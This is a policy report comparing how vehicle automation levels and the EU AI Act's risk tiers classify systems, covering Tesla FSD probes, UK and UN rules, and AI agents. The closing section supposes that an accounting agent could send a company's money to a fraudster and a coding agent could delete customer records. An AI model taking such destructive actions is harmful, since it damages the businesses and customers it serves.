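One is poor visibility. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla added software meant to detect when their view is impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the software did not detect the problem, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before impact. Tesla began work on an update the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash, and later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine. Tesla also described gaps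 in its data that the agency thought could have led the company to under-report crashes. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this step typically precedes a recall.

The other investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns sudden illegal manoeuvres. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. In most of them, the car went through a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. At least some of the cars that crashed at red lights had stopped completely before pulling out. A car that accelerates gently, at 2 metres per second squared, is 10 metres into the junction after about three seconds. In that time, the driver has to notice that the car is moving,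 realise that it shouldn't be, and brake. Some of these drivers may have been watching the road and still had too little time to react, unlike the many Autopilot drivers who had enough time but were not looking.

Both investigations have moved slowly. NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 February to submit some of its answers after the company said it still had 8,313 records to check by hand. Neither appears to have led to a recall by December 2026.

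The crash reports are hard for outsiders to interpret. Hill and Parkinson's November article, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026), relied on partly redacted federal records. A system can also be on during a crash without causing it. When a Tesla killed a woman in her Texas home in June 2026, investigators found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

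### The Level 2 loophole

Companies also have a reason to declare a low level, because California doesn't require a testing permit for Level 2. In 2020 Tesla told the state that its software for city streets was Level 2 and would still be Level 2 on release. Tesla therefore needed no permit, even though its chief executive was promising customers cars that would drive themselves.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman calls this the "Level 2 loophole". In *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), a post on his blog, he accused the industry of using it to put autonomous test vehicles on public roads without oversight, and of promoting J3016 as a basis for safety regulation despite SAE's own warning. He proposed that regulators apply ordinary vehicle rules to finished products that work like cruise control, and apply J3018, SAE's guidance on testing safely with a human driver,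 to vehicles under test.

This would have covered Tesla customers who tried out unfinished software without a professional test driver's training. It would also make the class depend on what happens on the road, which is easier to observe than a company's long-term plans. But regulators would still have to decide when testing ends, and Tesla changes its software after selling the car.

Tesla has since moved beyond supervised driving. On 3 September 2026 it began a commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The launch shows that a regulator learns little from a company's statement about one product at one time, though it doesn't prove that the software in customers' cars in 2020 was a prototype for a driverless taxi.

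Critics have also argued that the levels serve developers better than the public. Numbering them from 0 to 5 suggests that progress means more autonomy and that Level 5 is the goal, though in 2018 the head of the driverless-taxi company Waymo doubted that anyone would ever reach it. A city also can't tell from a vehicle's level what changes to its roads the vehicle requires. For example, Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the slow pods on a separate track at Heathrow Airport were both Level 4. A prototype with a safety driver can also count as Level 4, so a company can advertise a high level to investors while its cars rely on constant supervision.

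SAE International can fairly reply that it published a taxonomy and never offered the levels as a scale of safety. Since 2018 it has also specified that they are categories rather than a ranking by merit or technical sophistication. But this is a poor defence of regulators who use the levels to decide which companies need a permit, because that use makes the level a safety threshold, whatever SAE intended.

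### California's ruling on Tesla's product names

California had more success acting on the names of Tesla's products than on their level of automation. Its Department of Motor Vehicles filed a case against the company in November 2023 over the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla's website had also described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

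An administrative law judge agreed that the names were misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that on 16 December 2025 the department adopted the judge's findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla had already renamed its other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California, so the company kept both licences.

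The ruling made it harder to sell a car as self-driving while telling regulators that it only assists the driver. Names probably affect how much people trust a system. The federal investigators had also criticised the name "Autopilot", and noted that rivals preferred words such as "assist" and "team". But an owner who has used the system for a year has learned more about it from driving the car than from the advertising. If the system has driven 20,000 kilometres without a serious mistake, a new name is unlikely to make the owner start watching the road again. The ruling did not require Tesla to change how the car monitors its driver.

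### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, does not use the SAE levels. Under the act, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and the vehicle can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no one is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

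The maker's intention still matters, but ministers authorise a vehicle only if it meets the test in the places and conditions the maker designed it for. They must write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a condition that J3016 does not have.

The act requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for keeping the vehicle safe and legal. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat has not committed an offence. The authorities can fine the company or order it to fix the problem. The company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information it has to provide.

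Some features require a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who can take over when alerted. The user becomes responsible again when the time allowed for the handover ends. Other features need no such person, but a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as a breakdown. The division resembles SAE's boundary between Levels 3 and 4, but the UK uses it to assign specific duties to specific people.

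This also makes a low class less attractive. If Tesla tells the UK authorities that drivers have to supervise FSD, the drivers remain legally responsible, and the act allows ministers to ban terms that present the car as self-driving. If Tesla wants to free drivers from supervising FSD, it has to obtain authorisation and accept responsibility. But the act does little to keep drivers of supervised systems attentive, which Autopilot failed to do.

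The act's main provisions have hardly been tested in practice. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots before that.

### The UN's rules for driver assistance and automated driving

In 2024 the UN's vehicle forum adopted separate minimum requirements for supervised systems, called driver control assistance systems, which it treats as SAE Level 2 (UNECE, 2024). The car has to monitor whether the driver is engaged and give stronger warnings if the driver does not respond. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these systems never replace the driver, so the driver remains responsible for controlling the car. In the countries that apply the rule, manufacturers have a duty to check that someone is supervising, which the definition of Level 2 does not include.

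On 24 June 2026, the forum approved two texts for systems that do all the driving. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The other text, a global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but each country has to write it into its own law. Regulation 185 was not yet in force in December 2026, because United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will fail if more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

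Both texts rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A manufacturer might claim that its taxi will not hit a child who runs out from behind a parked van. It could argue that the taxi slows down whenever something blocks its view, and support this with thousands of simulated streets, track tests with a dummy and data from real roads. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must also define where the system can operate, show that their simulations are credible and submit their safety management to regular audits. The authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests.

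Road tests alone would take too long to show that an automated fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million kilometres. An automated fleet that was exactly as safe would have a 5% chance of covering 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash, because *e*⁻³ is about 0.05. A company would therefore need about 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fleet was no worse, and might have to start again after a major software update.

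Manufacturers must also keep monitoring their vehicles after sale, report safety problems to the authorities and use what they learn to revise their analysis of the hazards. Each vehicle must record data around safety-related events. These duties matter because a manufacturer can build a careful argument on a false assumption, as Boeing did about how pilots would respond to MCAS. Monitoring could expose the mistake, though perhaps only after someone has been hurt. Monitoring also deals with software that changes after sale better than a fixed level does.

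The approach depends heavily on the people who check the safety case. Sidley notes that the global text sets no numerical performance requirements. It requires, for instance, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but the manufacturer must show that any remaining risk is reasonable. An authority with few software specialists may struggle to challenge hundreds of pages of evidence from the company that built the system. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative said the country's national rules would add more detailed provisions to the UN draft.

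The United States supported the global text but has no comparable federal rule, and Sidley thought the country would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require manufacturers to submit safety cases, as the transport specialist Mark Fagan explained in The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*. For now, federal oversight of the Cybercab relies on older tools. NHTSA opened an audit on the day the service began, described in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), to examine how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain safety standards do not apply to a vehicle without manual controls.

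The UN's new rules still reflect the levels. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says they apply to Level 3 and above, because they cover systems that perform the entire driving task. As Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains, the rules also distinguish features that need a person to take over from those that don't, much as SAE separates Level 3 from Level 4. For features that do, the car must check that the person is ready before handing over, and bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds.

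Regulators therefore no longer accept a system's level in place of evidence that it is safe, but the level still helps determine which evidence a company must produce. Tesla's FSD can handle most of a journey through a city, but as long as Tesla specifies that a driver must supervise it, the system falls under the driver-assistance rule and needs no safety case under the new texts.

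## The EU AI Act's tiers by application, from 2019

The EU's AI Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider sells it for, whereas the vehicle rules classify it by what its maker expects the driver to do. The amount of human involvement rarely changes a system's class under the Act. Both schemes rely on the company's own description of its product.

### From a German pyramid to a European law

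In October 2019 Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a panel that advised the federal government, proposed sorting algorithmic systems into a pyramid of five levels by the likelihood and severity of the harm they could cause. The software in a drinks machine sat at the base and needed no special rules, because at worst it could keep a customer's money. Regulators would approve systems at higher levels in advance or monitor them continuously through a live connection, and would ban systems at the top. The panel also distinguished between decisions that people make with a computer's help, decisions in which the computer's output leaves them little real choice, and decisions that the computer makes alone, but it did not base the levels on this distinction.

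The European Commission's white paper of February 2020 divided AI applications into only two classes, high-risk and not high-risk. An application was high-risk if serious harm was likely in its sector, such as healthcare, and its particular use was also dangerous. A hospital's appointment system would not qualify, because scheduling errors rarely injure anyone. Hiring software and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, would be high-risk in any sector.

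In April 2021 the Commission proposed a law that replaced the sector test with a list of specific uses. It added a higher tier for a few banned practices and a lower one with light transparency duties. Parliament and the member states kept these tiers but changed what the law covers. The draft treated every listed use as high-risk, while the final text exempts some minor tasks. They also replaced the draft's definition of AI, a list of techniques, with one based on how a system works, including its autonomy, and added separate duties for general-purpose models. The act entered into force in August 2024.

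### Why lawmakers chose use over technology

*AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that legislators chose a technology-neutral definition of an AI system so that they would not have to update it whenever AI architectures changed. For example, the act has no legal category for AI agents, but they still meet its definition of an AI system. A statistical model from 2015 and a language model from 2026 belong in the same class if their providers sell both for ranking job applicants.

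Sorting by use also fits laws that already existed. Equality law protects job applicants whatever software reads their applications. Under EU product law, the maker of a lift or medical device states its purpose and must show before sale that it is safe for that purpose. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act's pre-sale checks follow this model. They see a weakness in its assumption that a product's risks stay fairly stable after sale, because an agent that plans and adapts may behave less predictably.

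A list of uses also lets a firm work out its duties before it sells anything, and those duties should be the same in every member state. However, the list can miss new uses. The Commission must review it every year and can add uses, but only within the eight areas the act already names. When considering an addition, the Commission must weigh, among other factors, how autonomously the system acts and whether a human can override it. Autonomy can therefore influence the list, even though it doesn't determine the class of a particular product.

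### How a provider finds its class

The table follows the act as amended in July 2026 by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Question | Where the rule is | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system at all? | Article 3(1) | The provider goes on to the other questions |
| Does it involve a banned practice? | Article 5 | Nobody may sell it or use it for that practice |
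| Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment? | Article 6(1) and Annex I | It is high-risk |
| Does its intended purpose include a listed use? | Article 6(2) and Annex III | It is high-risk unless exempt |
| Does it do only a minor task within that use, without profiling anyone? | Article 6(3) | It is exempt, but the provider must register it |
| Does it talk to people or generate content, for example? | Article 50 | Transparency duties apply, whether or not it is high-risk |

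The bans depend heavily on context. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build a recognition database, and recognising emotions in workplaces and schools. Emotion recognition elsewhere is generally legal but classed as high-risk.

The newest ban, which applies from December 2026, covers AI that produces sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It depends on what a system can do and how well the provider restrains it, as well as on the provider's stated purpose. A provider also breaks the law by selling a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get them without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

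For regulated products, a system is high-risk only if it is a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The 2026 amendments narrowed the term "safety component". In a lift, it covers software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger, but not software that only improves the service by deciding where an empty lift should wait. A convenience feature still counts if its failure would endanger people, for example by opening the doors onto an empty shaft.

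Cars and aircraft are also in Annex I, but in a part that leaves the detailed requirements to each industry's own law. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into that part.

### The eight areas of Annex III

Most of the debate about application tiers concerns Annex III, which covers systems that are not part of a regulated product. The second part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) stresses that Annex III's list is exhaustive and that only certain uses within each area are high-risk.

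| Area | Example of a high-risk use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the supply of water or electricity |
| Education and training | Deciding who gets into a university |
| Employment | Filtering or ranking job applicants |
| Essential private and public services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
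| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge to apply the law |

Small differences in use can determine whether a system is high-risk. A system that assesses only companies' balance sheets is not high-risk, but one that also scores individuals is. In the European Commission's draft examples for employment, a tool is not high-risk if a jobseeker uses it to rank vacancies. A similar tool, possibly with identical matching software, is high-risk if an employment agency uses it to match candidates to vacancies, because the agency's caseworkers may rely on it to decide who reaches an employer.

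### The exemptions and the exception for profiling

Article 6(3) exempts a system that falls within a listed use but poses no significant risk, which includes having no material influence on the outcome of a decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four grounds, and the system has to meet at least one. It may:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a report;
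- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment without making it.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it does one of these tasks. This rules out the exemption for many hiring tools, since most tools that judge applicants do so by evaluating their characteristics. The Commission's example is a background check that labels applicants low, medium or high risk.

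The draft guidelines do not always distinguish clearly between exempt and high-risk systems. They exempt a system that organises the information in CVs into a database that recruiters can search, but treat as high-risk a system that searches a CV database using the recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist. A recruiter who types "five years' experience, speaks Polish" might get much the same names from either. The draft also describes the database tool as performing a narrow procedural task but cites the exemption for preparatory tasks, which suggests that Commission staff found the two exemptions hard to tell apart.

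A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and give the documentation to authorities on request. The 2026 amendments still require registration, but with less information. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers expect.

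### What a class requires

The transparency duties in Article 50 are fairly light. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, providers must tell people they are dealing with an AI system and put machine-readable marks on generated content. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition. These duties began in August 2026, although providers of systems already on sale had four more months to add the marks. They apply on top of the Act's other requirements, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants must identify itself as AI and also meet the high-risk requirements.

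Those requirements are much heavier. The provider of a high-risk system has to:

- identify and reduce its risks throughout its life;
- use suitable data and check it for bias;
- write technical documentation and make the system keep logs;
- explain its limits to the organisations that use it;
- design it so that people can oversee it;
- make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose;
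- run a quality management system, assess compliance before sale and register the product;
- monitor it after sale and report serious incidents.

Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance, and only biometric systems on that list may need an outside assessor. A provider that follows the EU's official technical standards is presumed to comply. The employer, bank or agency using the system also has duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee it. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* adds that public authorities, and firms that assess creditworthiness or price insurance, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a system. The high-risk duties have been postponed and will apply to Annex III systems from December 2027 and to regulated products from August 2028.

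For the recruiter's tool, the duties to check data for bias and to monitor results after sale act directly on the hazard.

### Where autonomy enters

The act's definition of an AI system covers machines "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infer how to produce their outputs. This definition excludes some software but does little to distinguish among the rest. Nannini and colleagues point out that it covers both an agent that asks for approval at every step and one that never asks. A points table that a bank wrote by hand probably falls outside the act because it infers nothing, even if the bank uses it to refuse loans automatically.

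The act comes closest to grading autonomy in its rules on human oversight. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override it and stop it safely. A tool that only ranks applicants mainly needs protection against overreliance, but one that sends rejection letters by itself also needs a way to stop them before they go out. Two competent people must normally confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it.

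The act doesn't specify how much oversight each level of autonomy requires, so providers have to judge that themselves. Article 14 also applies only to systems already classified as high-risk.

The exemptions in Article 6(3) work partly as an autonomy test, because they depend on how much the system shapes a decision. In terms of the four-stage model of 2000, they mostly cover software that gathers or organizes information, while software that evaluates people or recommends a choice stays high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot get an exemption simply by adding a human reviewer. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the system's own task is minor. This avoids the incentive that Article 22 of the GDPR creates to add a nominal reviewer.

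But the test can only take systems out of the high-risk class, when they do very little. A system does not become high-risk because it does a great deal. A program that shortlists applicants for a recruiter to check is high-risk, as is one that rejects applicants unaided, but an unattended agent moving a furniture shop's website is not.

Agents make it easier for a provider to divide a process such as hiring into separate tasks and claim an exemption for each agent. One agent might extract qualifications, another compare them with the job description and a third arrange interviews. Under the guidelines, the Commission would treat the agents as a single system if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

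### An office assistant that shortlists applicants

Suppose a software company sells a general assistant that drafts emails, summarises documents and searches shared folders. An employer receives 200 applications for a job and tells the assistant to pick the best ten. The Act lists shortlisting applicants as a high-risk use, and the assistant has to evaluate each applicant to do it, so an exemption is very unlikely, even if a recruiter reads the ten names and can add others.

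A system's intended purpose is the one its provider states in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The general part of the European Commission's draft guidelines describes what happens if those materials are vague or contradictory.

| What the software company's materials say | Class of the assistant as sold | Who has the provider's duties for shortlisting |
|---|---|---|
| It can handle any office task, with no stated limits | High-risk | The software company |
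| The terms of service exclude hiring, but an advertisement shows a recruiter ranking CVs | High-risk | The software company |
| Every document clearly excludes hiring and all other listed uses | Not high-risk | The employer, if it has changed the intended purpose |

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers openly promote their products for recruitment. The presumption would make it harder for a company to profit from a use while disclaiming it, as Tesla could when it sold "Full Self-Driving" as driver assistance. It could also put many ordinary assistants in the high-risk class because of tasks most customers never give them. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission was still taking comments on the draft in July 2026.

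If the company has clearly excluded hiring, Article 25 applies. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, as does anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The software company then stops being the provider of that system. It would normally have to give the new provider documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, but the amended article exempts it if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system.

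The employer then has to document and test an assistant that it did not build and may not be able to inspect. A firm that hires five people a year would be unwise to do this just to save a recruiter a few afternoons. It could buy a dedicated hiring tool, read the applications itself, or keep using the assistant and hope that nobody notices it is ignoring the requirements. Violations would be hard to detect, because an authority can check the software company's website but can't easily see what an employer types into the assistant.

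It is also unclear how much an employer must do to change the assistant's intended purpose. The act separately recognises "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside the intended purpose. A manager who once pastes in a few CVs may only be misusing the assistant, in which case nobody becomes the provider of a high-risk system and the applicants get none of the protections attached to one. An employer that writes a standing instruction to shortlist for every vacancy has more plausibly given the assistant a new purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted in June that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on these responsibilities.

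### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado's AI act of 2024, as passed, treated a system as high-risk if, once deployed, it made a "consequential" decision or was a substantial factor in one. These included decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. The office assistant would become high-risk when the employer relied on its shortlist, whatever the software company had written. The employer would have to assess the system's impact, notify applicants and let rejected ones appeal, but would not normally take on the developer's duties. Legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 and considered bills to narrow or replace it, so the 2024 text is a better guide to how such a law can work than to what firms in Colorado must now do.

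South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the Commission's 2020 white paper. AI counts as "high-impact" only if it is used in a listed area, such as energy, healthcare, hiring or lending, and can significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights. Businesses that provide it must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible and arrange human oversight. The act has no banned tier, and it adds safety duties for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, while the EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the high-risk rules.

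Korean businesses have to decide whether their AI is high-impact, but they can ask the science ministry to confirm their decision. In the EU, a provider that is unsure can ask the Commission's service desk or a national authority, but it remains responsible for the classification.

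## Where application tiers have missed or misplaced systems

The European Commission's 2021 proposal classified each system by its purpose, so it had no category for a model that people could use for almost anything. That gap became hard to ignore after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Under the proposal, a company that trained a large language model might have had no duties, because it had not specified a high-risk use. A small firm that built a hiring tool on the model would have had to document and test a model it could not inspect. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that lawmakers added separate rules late in the negotiations for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many systems.

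### Classifying models by capability

Since August 2025, the AI Act has generally required providers of general-purpose models to document them, inform the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which is risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect the EU's market or society, and can spread through the many systems that use the model.

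A model can enter this class in two ways, the first of which depends on the amount of computation used to train it. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model belongs in the class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold, though the two models would probably behave much alike.

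Outsiders can estimate training compute more easily than they can check what a provider intends. But the figure leaves out the computing power an agent uses while it works and the tools its user gives it. A compute threshold also becomes outdated quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training, so the Commission has to update it when necessary. A provider can also contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

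The second way is for the Commission to designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. Annex XIII of the act lists what the Commission must consider, beginning with the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute. The act's introductory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also mentions the number of users, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can access. So autonomy can help put a model in the higher class, but the act provides no scale for measuring it and no rule for how much it should count.

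Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing), reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. Gardhouse and colleagues list four risks that every provider following the code must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict the model or hold it back. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the category of "systemic risk" is so flexible that it makes uncertainty part of the law instead of resolving it. The compute threshold gives providers a number to work with, which hides some of that uncertainty.

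Two American states also regulate the most advanced models however customers use them, whether to rank job applicants or to write poems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue figure. Under both laws, these developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

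### How often the class is unclear

appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) found that 40% of systems could belong in either the high-risk or the low-risk class. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, applied the drafts of the act to 106 systems from a public library of business uses.

| Class | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
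| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |

The Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. In this sample the share could range from 18% to 58%, depending on how authorities resolved the unclear cases. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were low-risk, but seven of the ten for accounting and finance were unclear.

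Much of the doubt was about what the listed uses covered. Software that predicts when a machine will need repair often runs outside the machine, so it was unclear whether the software could be a "safety component" of the machine. It was also unclear whether a component still counted if a backup would prevent harm when the component failed. Banks must by law look for money laundering, and appliedAI could not tell whether the software banks use for this was therefore doing law enforcement on behalf of the state.

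These figures probably overstate the uncertainty today. The EU institutions told appliedAI that most of the unclear cases could fall into the lower risk class. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* page, the 2023 analysis did not consider the exemptions for minor tasks in Article 6(3), and results were unclear partly because the systems were thinly described. Another study of the 2021 draft, *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), classified AI products and projects from Germany with the help of computer scientists and lawyers. It found that the act would regulate only about 30% of them, but also that it was often unclear whether a provision applied.

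The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* applied the final text of the act to a much larger sample of 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German start-ups. A language model classified the uses, and people reviewed the results. The study could not classify 69 of the start-ups. It put 142 of the other 559 (25.4%) in the high-risk class and concluded that the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% did not hold for German start-ups.

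That conclusion does not follow, because the institute classified each start-up by its riskiest use, while the Commission had estimated the share of all applications that were high-risk. The start-ups averaged about four uses each. If each use had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, about 25% of start-ups would have at least one high-risk use (1 − 0.93⁴). Uses within one company tend to resemble each other, so the true rate per use is probably above 7%, but could still be within the Commission's range. The institute also ignored the Article 6(3) exemptions.

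The institute's examples are more useful than its total. Shift-planning software might be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers, but high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. A fault-prediction tool may be low-risk in a factory and high-risk in a wind turbine. The institute suggests that the act's assumption of one intended purpose per use may not always hold.

Practitioners also struggle to classify their own systems. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built an online questionnaire from the act's rules and tested it with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. In a pilot with 11 of them, only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using it on their own. Of the 67 who then used the final version unsupervised, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of these mentioned the question of whether other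 EU laws required an outside assessment of their product. The pilot group found it hardest to classify systems that had many functions or were still in development. When asked about banned practices, several people thought about how someone might misuse their system rather than what it was for, and often misclassified it as a result.

Except for a few such mistakes, these studies show only that classification was uncertain, because no court or authority had ruled on the systems in question. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on high-risk classification, publishing a draft in May (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

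Lawmakers have already narrowed the act in one place and expanded it in another. The European Parliament and Council narrowed the term "safety component" in 2026 because the original definition risked putting too many systems in the high-risk class. They also added the ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent, a harmful use the original list of banned practices had missed, because "nudification" apps had become widespread since 2024.

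### Why agents fit badly

Gardhouse and colleagues consider the act's assumption that risks stay stable after sale weaker for agents. They think the same of its assumptions that a regulator can tell where a system begins and ends when it goes on sale, and that each company involved has a clear role. Their article opens with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and stocked what employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. An improved version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Someone who had tested only its ability to order stock would not have predicted this behavior.

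Running a shop is not on the act's list of high-risk uses, and the losses were small. Agents with other unlisted uses could do much more damage. Nannini and colleagues map common kinds of agent to the rules each one triggers, and four of these mappings are shown here.

| Agent | What it may do | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screen CVs, rank candidates, draft rejections | High-risk |
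| Customer service | Look up orders, issue refunds | Transparency duties; high-risk if it forms part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Accounting | Check invoices, trigger payments | High-risk only if it assesses creditworthiness |
| Coding | Run code, change software, use cloud infrastructure | Transparency duties |

The accounting agent could send a company's money to a fraudster, and the coding agent could delete the furniture shop's customer records. Neither falls in the high-risk tier, because the tiers depend on the area of use and on whose rights are at stake, while the hazard comes from what the agent can access. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft European standard on cybersecurity flags open-ended code execution as a risk. But that standard supports the duties on high-risk systems, so a company selling an ordinary coding agent does not have to follow it.

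Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. A coding agent therefore stays outside the high-risk class even when its user stops approving each command.

The duties may not suit an agent even if it is in the right class. High-risk systems must be accurate, which is easy to define for image-recognition software because someone can label the right answers in advance. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. No single allocation is correct, so a provider could report an accuracy score that is little evidence of whether the agent treats people well.

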